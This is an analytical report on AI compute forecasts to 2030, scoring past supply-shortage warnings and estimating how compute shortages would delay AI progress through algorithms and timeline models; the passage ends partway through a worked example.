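Forecasters have also estimated when physical limits would slow AI as a whole. Most of their forecasts are for 2030, so the final results are years away. But by late 2026, AI companies had built power capacity faster than the best-known forecast allowed for. Memory and packaging had also held back chip production more than any of the six inputs had. No known loss of AI compute has yet followed a warning about those six inputs. On reasonable assumptions, one more such warning should move a compute forecast by about a week.

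### The forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had taken around 2×10²⁵ FLOP. For each possible limit, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run that supply would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can gather 10% to 40% of the available chips or distributed power.

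| Possible limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Steps that must run one after another | n/a | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, which would continue the fourfold trend. It expected power to limit growth first and chip manufacturing second, but found that power would probably be sufficient until 2030.

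Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would need about 6 GW. It took the 27 MW that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and multiplied it by 5,000 to account for the larger run. It then divided by 24, because it expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long.

Two projections from 2025 extended past trends. One used data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and put the leading system in June 2030 at 9 GW. The other is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI. Its method comes down to a division:

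growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI projected that each year training compute would grow 4.2-fold, efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% and runs would lengthen by 10% to 20%. At those rates, the power needed would grow 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Longer runs need less power at any moment because they spread the same calculation over more days. Many runs already exceeded 100 days, so EPRI expected run length to grow more slowly than before.

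In its summary of the work, Epoch AI put the power demand of the largest training run in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, but cautioned that the forecast did not model supply bottlenecks in detail. The range is therefore an estimate of how much power AI companies will want, and is weak evidence of how much they will be able to get.

CSIS was much gloomier in 2025, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. It based this partly on its conclusion that the country had effectively no spare generating capacity and that every new gigawatt of data centers needed a new gigawatt of generation. American power plants' rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but wind and solar had replaced coal, and they contribute less when demand peaks. CSIS counted 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity toward meeting peak demand, compared with 13% of a solar farm's, and by that measure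 total capacity had not grown at all.

That conclusion was too strong. The United States was on course to add a record 21 GW of data centers in 2026, and most of them still relied on the grid. The measure covers the hours of highest demand, when some data centers can agree to use less grid power.

Epoch AI became less worried about power over the same period. In a December 2025 newsletter, included in its research list *AI energy use*, it argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Two months earlier, it had sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

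The pessimistic view persists. In November 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported the IEA's finding that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers. If so, a small setback could slow growth, though none has yet.

### Power capacity by late 2026

The 2024 forecast was too cautious about power. Epoch AI assumed that American data center capacity would grow by about 15% a year, which left 30 GW for AI in 2030. Epoch later estimated that AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If power followed the same split, the United States had about 22 GW, nearly three-quarters of the 2030 figure, with more than four years to go.

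EPRI's starting estimate of American AI capacity, 5 GW in August 2025, also looks low. The world total a few months later was 30 GW, and even half of that would be three times EPRI's figure. Forecasts for 2030 cannot be precise when estimates of current capacity differ this much.

The largest site in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW for its computing hardware. By November, the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has about 1,037 MW. The record for power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for compute had doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more calculation with the same power.

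Individual sites have been harder to predict than the total. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW in 2026, counting cooling and other overhead. By November 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW. OpenAI's Abilene campus, at 824 MW before overhead, was borderline, and every other site was smaller.

Colossus 2 gives a rough test of the 2×10²⁹ FLOP forecast. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI expected companies to adopt. A company using the whole site for 100 days at 40% of its maximum speed could complete a run of about 8×10²⁷ FLOP, 1/26 of the forecast size. Compute at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continues, the largest site could complete a run of the forecast size by mid-2029,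 so the forecast is on schedule.

### Why 21 GW is not a forecast

Extending the power record to June 2030 gives about 21 GW at one site. The 45 months from September 2026 to June 2030 contain 4.5 doublings at ten months each, which multiplies 946 MW by almost 23. The result is more than twice the 9 GW projection and above the top of the range for 2030 training runs.

Construction plans suggest a much lower number. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend predicts about 3.8 GW. To return to the trend by June 2030, the largest site would have to grow more than ninefold in two years, to 21 GW. Companies could still announce new sites or enlarge others, but a campus of that size would use more electricity than all American data centers combined used on average in 2024.

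The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the record doubles every 14 months, the largest site in June 2030 will have about 9 GW, the same as the earlier projection. Two years of data from a handful of sites is not enough to tell which rate will hold, especially since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The record also rises in jumps. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the first of two sites more than three times as large was due to open. A forecaster who looked only at the record could mistake that gap for a slowdown.

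The largest training run could use less or more power than the largest site, so even an accurate forecast of the largest site would not give the size of the largest run. A company may use a site to serve customers and run many experiments at once, so that no single run gets all of it. It can also connect several campuses for one run, as Google DeepMind has done. EPRI reports that companies have synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

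### Why growth in chip compute slowed after 2023

According to Epoch AI, the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Much of the slowdown came from the end of a temporary boost from a change of chip, so it is weaker evidence of a physical limit than its size suggests.

In 2023 Nvidia's customers switched from the A100 chip to the H100, which does 8-bit calculations about 3.2 times as fast. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales to separate the effect of better chips from the effect of more chips.

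| Nvidia's AI chips | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold in the quarter | 174,000 | 466,000 | 2.7-fold |
| Average compute per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.2-fold |
| Total compute sold, in H100-equivalents | 77,000 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold |

By the end of 2023, nearly all the chips Nvidia sold were H100s or closely related models, so the gain from switching to them could not be repeated until the next generation arrived. Without that gain, Nvidia's growth in 2023 would have been 2.7-fold, close to the later rate for the whole industry.

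This explanation is incomplete, because chips kept improving after 2023. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and each chip did more, the number of chips must have grown more slowly than that. Packaging and memory are the most likely reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that logic, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by high-bandwidth memory.

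The packaging figures fit this account. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from about 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. As capacity grew, the shortage eased, and AI chip output rose until memory became scarce.

Memory shows most of the signs of a binding constraint that Santos and Hani list. The four largest chip designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory made in the second half of 2025, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. That increase is weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems, because each new chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

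A lack of money does not explain the slowdown well. AI companies' demand for compute kept growing quickly, and Sevilla found that demand for tokens was outpacing supply. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026 and was growing fourfold a year.

Money could become a limit later. Epoch AI's research list *AI data centers* includes an August 2026 analysis in which Epoch considered financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But it also includes a June estimate that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need savings, loans or investors to keep expanding.

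A power shortage does not explain the timing of the slowdown well, because growth in chip sales had already slowed in 2024, while CSIS described electricity as suddenly becoming a constraint in 2025. Memory was also sold out, which suggests that companies would have installed more chips if they could have bought them. Satya Nadella's remarks about Microsoft suggest that some chips sat unused for lack of power, but there is no sign that enough did to reduce the industry's orders.

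Epoch AI has found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the compute it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

Although those shipments came months after Qatar's shutdown, they are weak evidence about how the helium shortage affected production after early June. Factories make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before shipment, so most of this production took place between March and early June, when many chipmakers still had helium in stock.

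### Scoring the warnings

The table gives one prominent warning for each of the six inputs. "Notice" means the time between the warning and the date when the harm was supposed to appear.

| Input | Date of warning | Claimed effect | Effect on AI compute by December 2026 | Notice, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Spring 2021 | Taiwan's drought would worsen the chip shortage | None found | Under 3 |
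| Neon | March 2022 | Chipmakers would run short after using their stocks | None found | 7–9 |
| Enriched uranium | April 2022 | American HALEU production would fall short of demand through 2027 | None | About 70 |
| Gas turbines | 2025 | Gas plants ordered then would rarely open before 2030 | None found | About 60 |
| Transformers | April 2026 | Half of the year's American data centers would be late or canceled | Little or none | Up to 9 |
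| Helium | June 2026 | Finished AI chips would probably run short | None found so far | 3–12 |

No known loss of AI compute followed any of these warnings. The warnings about water and neon exaggerated the threat to chipmakers. The transformer warning was a distorted version of a forecast about late projects. The uranium warning was right about the fuel, but no AI company was relying on the affected reactors yet. CSIS was right about slow turbine deliveries but did not foresee how quickly developers would switch to other generators. The helium warning could still come true, because it covers the period to June 2027.

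Forecasters who expected little harm have done better. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't seriously disrupt the growth of compute, although it could slow data center construction. Oxford Economics also expressed little concern about helium that month.

Other warnings about physical supply came true. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were limiting the production of AI chips, and both limits persisted into 2025. AI companies were already buying nearly all of these components, so they could not take supply from other users as they could with neon, helium or transformers. The poor record of the six warnings is therefore weak evidence against warnings of a memory shortage.

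### How much the record can prove

Six cases are too few to measure how reliable such warnings are. Only the warnings about water, neon and transformers are old enough to have a clear result. Even if half of all such warnings were correct, there would be a one-in-eight chance of three failing in a row.

The turbine and transformer cases are also closer to one test than two, because the record American construction in 2026 is the main evidence against both warnings. All six cases come from a few years when investors were unusually willing to pay for scarce equipment. In a recession, companies might not have rescued a delayed project or paid several times the normal price for a gas.

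The forecasters are not independent either. Epoch AI contributed to all three numerical forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and CSIS both used data center figures from SemiAnalysis, which also supplied much of the later evidence that power was less of a problem than many feared. An error in SemiAnalysis's count of data centers could affect both the forecasts and the evidence used to check them.

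Some warnings may have failed because people acted on them. When utilities and turbine makers quoted long waits, developers ordered engines and fuel cells. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas plants that would serve data centers directly, about six times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Companies will probably never build much of it, but even a small part could offset a serious shortage of grid power.

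A policymaker and a forecaster should score such a warning differently. The turbine warning may have been correct about what would have happened if nobody had responded, and therefore useful to a policymaker. But a forecaster has to predict what will happen after people respond, so a warning that prompts a successful response still counts as a false alarm. Forecasters also can't assume that people will always respond. If AI companies started ignoring warnings because earlier ones had come to nothing, later warnings would be more likely to come true.

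Some of the measures that eased shortages would have happened without a warning. Korean companies had planned their neon plant before the invasion of Ukraine, and high prices gave suppliers enough reason to move helium containers after Qatar's shutdown.

### When a long backlog means faster growth

A backlog grows whenever customers order faster than factories deliver, even if deliveries are rising. Suppose a turbine maker has 20 GW on order and produces 10 GW a year, so a new customer waits two years. Over the next year, the maker receives 30 GW of new orders and raises production to 15 GW. The backlog grows to 35 GW and the wait to about two years and four months, although customers are receiving 50% more capacity than before.

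Those orders are also evidence about future compute, because a company that pays a deposit on a turbine usually expects to have chips to run with it. GE Vernova's order book more than doubled in the year to June 2026, which was partly a sign that data center developers and utilities had raised their forecasts. Someone who had expected AI investment to level off therefore had a reason to predict more compute.

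The inference is weaker when buyers order speculatively or place duplicate orders with several suppliers. It reverses if the backlog grows while deliveries fall.

### How far one warning should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a harmful shortage after a warning. Let H be a shortage that leaves the world's AI compute 20% below its expected path, and let W be a prominent warning about the same input in the same year. Then

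P(H | W) = P(W | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(W | H) × P(H) + P(W | no H) × P(no H)]

The calculation needs three numbers, and the evidence only loosely supports each one. P(H), the probability before the warning, is 5% a year for each of the six inputs. That is probably too high, because there was no known loss of that size in any of the 36 combinations of input and year from 2021 to 2026.

P(W | H), the rate of true alarms, is 80% here, on the assumption that the press would notice most serious shortages in time. There are no cases to check this against.

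P(W | no H) is the rate of false alarms. Prominent warnings appeared in about nine of the 36 combinations of resource and year: neon and uranium in 2022, helium in 2026, turbines and transformers in 2025 and 2026, and water in 2021 and 2026. That suggests a rate of 25%, although counting every alarming headline would give a higher one.

With these numbers,

P(H | W) = 0.80 × 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.14

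The warning raises the probability of a harmful shortage from 5% to 14%, but such a shortage remains unlikely. If compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, a 20% loss sets it back about 85 days. The rise of about 9 percentage points should therefore push the average forecast for compute back by 9% of 85 days, or about eight days.

Other evidence deserves a different response. The rates below are also assumptions, and each row starts from the same 5%.

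| Evidence | Appears before a harmful shortage | Appears otherwise | New probability | Change in compute forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent warning | 80% | 25% | 14% | 8 days later |
| Warning from a source that issues them most years | 90% | 60% | 7% | 2 days later |
| Longer backlog with rising deliveries | 20% | 40% | 3% | 2 days earlier |
| Confirmed cuts in deliveries that large chipmakers cannot replace | 60% | 2% | 61% | 48 days later |

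The last row has by far the largest effect because that kind of evidence rarely appears without real harm. A low false-alarm rate matters more here than catching every shortage. On these assumptions, confirmed cuts would miss 40% of harmful shortages but should still move a forecast six times as far as a prominent warning.

Several warnings deserve more weight than one only if they rest on separate evidence. Two independent warnings would raise the probability from 5% to 35%. But several news reports in spring 2026 repeated or distorted the same Sightline estimate of data center delays, so together they deserved about as much weight as that estimate alone.

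A lasting slowdown is less likely than a one-time loss but would cause a longer delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shortage will cut compute growth from 2.6-fold to twofold a year for at least five years. A prominent warning with the same alarm rates raises that chance to about 3%. Such a slowdown would delay the level of compute expected in five years by almost two years, so the warning moves the average forecast date for that level back by about two weeks.

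The starting probability also varies by input. For high-bandwidth memory, 30% might be more reasonable than 5%, because AI companies already buy almost all of it and its supply has limited chip production before. The same prominent warning would then raise the probability of a harmful shortage to 58% and move the compute forecast back by about 24 days, three times as far as a warning about neon or water would.

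## How much delay a compute shortage causes once algorithms are counted

If a shortage removed a tenth of the world's AI compute, AI capability would fall about three to six weeks behind schedule. Better algorithms would make up part of the loss, but how much depends on whether researchers can keep improving them with less compute. Whether they can changes the delay by weeks after a one-time loss, but it can change the delay by years if there is a lasting slowdown in compute growth.

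### Delay from a one-time loss

If compute doubles every D months and a shock removes a fraction f of it, compute falls behind its old path by

delay = D × log2(1/(1 − f))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to regain the lost compute. If half of all compute is lost, one doubling restores it, so the delay is one doubling time, D. The table uses a doubling time of nine months, the recent pace for new AI chips. Its last column assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year despite the loss, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and doubles every 4.1 months.

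| Compute lost | Delay in compute, months | Delay in effective compute, months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 4.1 |

The middle column also gives the delay in effective compute if algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments. After a 10% loss of compute, experiments would run 1.4 months behind. Algorithms would eventually fall 1.4 months behind too, and so would effective compute, which is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

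### Why a cut in new chips costs less

The formula applies to the whole stock of compute, but a shortage of neon or helium affects only new chips, because chips already in data centers keep running. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips added in the latest quarter make up about a fifth of it. A 30% cut in one quarter's new chips therefore leaves the stock 6% short, which is a delay of 0.8 months instead of the 4.6 months that a 30% cut in the whole stock would cause.

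The delay also shrinks with time if factories return to their original production schedule. A year later the stock is 2.5 times as large, so the same missing chips make up 2.5% of it and the delay falls to about ten days. But if the shortage slowed construction of new factories, production would stay below schedule and the delay would last.

A leading developer could lose more than these figures suggest if its training depends on the newest chips, or less if it outbids other buyers for the chips factories still make.

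### When compute growth slows

Growth rates multiply, so they are easiest to compare as logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of a 2.5-fold increase is 0.916, and that of a threefold increase is 1.099. Halving the logarithm for compute growth means that compute grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and doubles every 18 months instead of every nine.

| | Normal growth | Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion |
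|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (log growth a year) | 0.916 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| Algorithms (log growth a year) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.549 |
| Effective compute (log growth a year) | 2.015 | 1.557 | 1.007 |
| Effective compute (yearly increase) | 7.5-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Slowdown | None | 23% | 50% |
| Arrival of a milestone due in 4 years | 4 years | 5.2 years | 8 years |

The same fall in compute growth delays the milestone by 14 months in one case and by four years in the other. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute a shortage would remove could still misjudge the delay by almost three years.

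### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by measuring how much capability has risen, subtracting what extra compute can explain and crediting algorithms with the rest. An error in measuring capability or in estimating the effect of compute therefore leads to an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. The best known, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), is a fall of about two-thirds a year. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI covers all the methods used to build a model and puts the fall at 90% a year.

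Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share a training recipe but differ in training compute, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds. The less it adds, the more of the industry's overall improvement must come from algorithms. Llama 2 implied a fourfold gain a year from algorithms, and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain. The central estimate was sixfold, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

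Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for only a 2.1-fold gain a year between 2012 and 2023. They added up the effects of known inventions, so their figure leaves out anything they could not identify or measure.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain a year | Slowdown if compute growth halves and algorithms are unaffected |
|---|---|---|
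| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 28% |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3-fold | 23% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 21% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 17% |
| Anson Ho's 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 14% |

Faster algorithmic progress makes compute matter less, but the slowdown varies only by a factor of two across the table. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more, because if it does, the slowdown is 50% at every rate of progress.

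### The time horizon model

Whitfill and colleagues make the clearest case that algorithms would slow in proportion, because in their model algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Their result follows in three steps, with all growth rates in logarithms:

growth in time horizon = ε × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute

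growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in total research compute

ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. As before, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The second line holds once algorithms have adjusted to a change in compute, which takes months. The third line assumes training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute.

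Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates, so by the last equation ε must have been steady too. If ε stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models with the same algorithms, with the same slope in every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. It explained 95% after they also corrected for the inefficient mix of model size and training data in some models. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

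The test is fairly weak, as they acknowledge. It uses only two model families, and they inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models, which suggests that each further increase in compute may yield a slightly smaller gain.

To illustrate the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend predicts. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the researchers allow for the flattening, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

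These delays come from a company's spending plans, but a physical shortage that slowed compute growth as much would have the same effect in the model. The model also assumes that a software-only takeoff can't happen, in which AI researchers would improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. A chip shortage might hardly delay such a takeoff.

Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption a little in an appendix by letting human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as it had been, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the same formula gives 40%, and if research labor tripled every year it would give 32%.

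### What newer time horizon data change

The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months. METR, the research nonprofit that developed the measure, has since updated its tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that on the new tasks, the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward.

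This acceleration doesn't fit the model, in which growth in the time horizon speeds up only if growth in compute does. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate. If they are right, the old relationship explains only about two-thirds of the recent pace. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the growth that the model attributes to compute may therefore have come from new methods.

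The faster trend also shortens the illustrative delay. Counting from the end of 2025, a milestone due at the end of 2029 on the seven-month trend would arrive around the middle of 2028 on the 131-day trend. OpenAI's compute growth would barely have begun to slow by then, so the slowdown would have had little time to delay the milestone.

### Algorithms that need large scale

A compute shortage could also make existing algorithms less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

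Most individual algorithmic improvements since 2017 saved less than half the compute, and the savings didn't grow with scale. The switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved more, and its savings grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 1/29 to reach a more demanding one.

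Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to the scale of leading models in 2023. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes accounted for 88% of it in logarithms: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more as models grow. (Some later papers quote a total of 6,930-fold from an earlier version of the work.)

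If 88% of algorithmic progress slowed along with compute and the rest continued, halving compute growth would slow the growth of effective compute by 47%. That estimate is probably too high, because the transformer already saved a lot of compute in small models, and that part of the gain doesn't depend on compute growth. The estimate also relies on a very long extrapolation, from experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to leading models with hundreds of billions or more.

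Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy or chip supply could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that scarce compute would make some inventions harder to find, since a method that helps only large models may look useless in a small test.

But researchers choose which kinds of algorithms to look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to search for methods that work well at a fixed size, as many university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past data how well that would work, because no leading company has had to try it for long.

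### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company short of compute might hire more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully or get more from small ones. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labor. If the elasticity is above 1, more labor can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is near zero, extra researchers are almost useless without more experiments.

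Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

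They did respond that way, and the first model gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second model measures research compute by the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero means almost no substitution.

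Suppose compute and labor start out equally important and a shortage removes 30% of a company's research compute. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, the company could keep up its research effort by expanding its research staff by 34%, but if it is zero, effort falls by 30% however many people the company hires.

In the second model, algorithmic progress depends on research compute divided by training compute, so the model implies less harm from shortages than it first appears to. If a shortage reduced both by 30%, the company could run as many near-full-size experiments as before, because the full size would be smaller too. Algorithmic progress would slow only if the company cut experiments to protect its final training run, which seems the easiest response when compute is short.

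The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to estimate many of the wages. They also assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. But Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu point out that the second model's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

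Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare the teams' progress. Asking research managers how much faster they could work with twice the staff or twice the compute would be cheaper.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, a compute shortage reduced a company's experiments but not its research staff. AI systems that do research need compute to run, so as they take over more of the work, a shortage reduces labor as well as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can move compute from experiments to AI labor, but this helps only if the labor produces more progress per chip than the experiments would.

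The opposite effect could be larger, because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. If this loop became strong enough, progress would accelerate even with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and slower compute growth would matter less.

Cunningham and colleagues use a model to estimate that the loop would produce self-sustaining acceleration if each additional point on a capability index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025, which works out to 9% a point.

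Even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point. The loop also looked weak in tests where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

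According to Tadepalli, such an acceleration requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to become cheaper to run on tasks it can already do. The first requirement appears easier to meet. In a simulation with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both requirements were met 49% of the time. The inputs only reflect the range of published estimates, so Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability that the acceleration will happen.

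The simulation also leaves out compute for experiments, which a chip shortage would most obviously reduce, but it does show how a one-time loss of compute would affect AI labor. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient to run on a given task each year. At that rate, if a shortage removed 20% of the compute that runs AI researchers, efficiency gains alone would restore the lost labor in about three months.

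### How timeline models treat compute

The documentation for AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models that work in a similar way, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. In both, research effort depends on the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers, and on the share of research tasks that AI can do. This effort improves software, with diminishing returns. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and AI reaches a milestone when effective compute passes a required level. A compute shortage would therefore slow AI progress by limiting experiments, AI labor and training.

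The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model uses METR's time horizon data to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

According to the AI Futures Project, the model already assumes that growth in compute and human labor slows the further ahead it projects. Adding a delay to the model's date for expected limits on power or chips may therefore count the same slowdown twice. Only a shortage that slows growth more than the model assumes should move the date.

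AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year, so the company's own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. A supply shortage would slow the growth of the world's compute. If that growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, half the projected rate in logarithms, and the company kept gaining share at the same pace, its compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, a rate only one-third lower in logarithms.

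Recent changes to these forecasts have been much larger than a typical supply warning would justify. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the performance of new models. Qatar had stopped producing helium in March, but he did not cite supply shortages as a reason. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later shortened the forecasts slightly further.

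METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model to fewer parts and finds its conclusions fairly robust. METR is mainly uncertain about how to measure algorithmic progress and how much real research a given amount of effective compute can automate. The assumptions that delay automation most in this model are steeper diminishing returns to software research and slower automation.

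### A forecast for one invented warning

Suppose newspapers report in January 2027 that an export ban could leave chip factories short of an essential gas. A forecaster who expects AI to reach some milestone in January 2031 wants to know how far to move that date.

Under the assumptions used earlier for a prominent warning, the news raises the probability of a harmful shortage from 5% to 14.4%.

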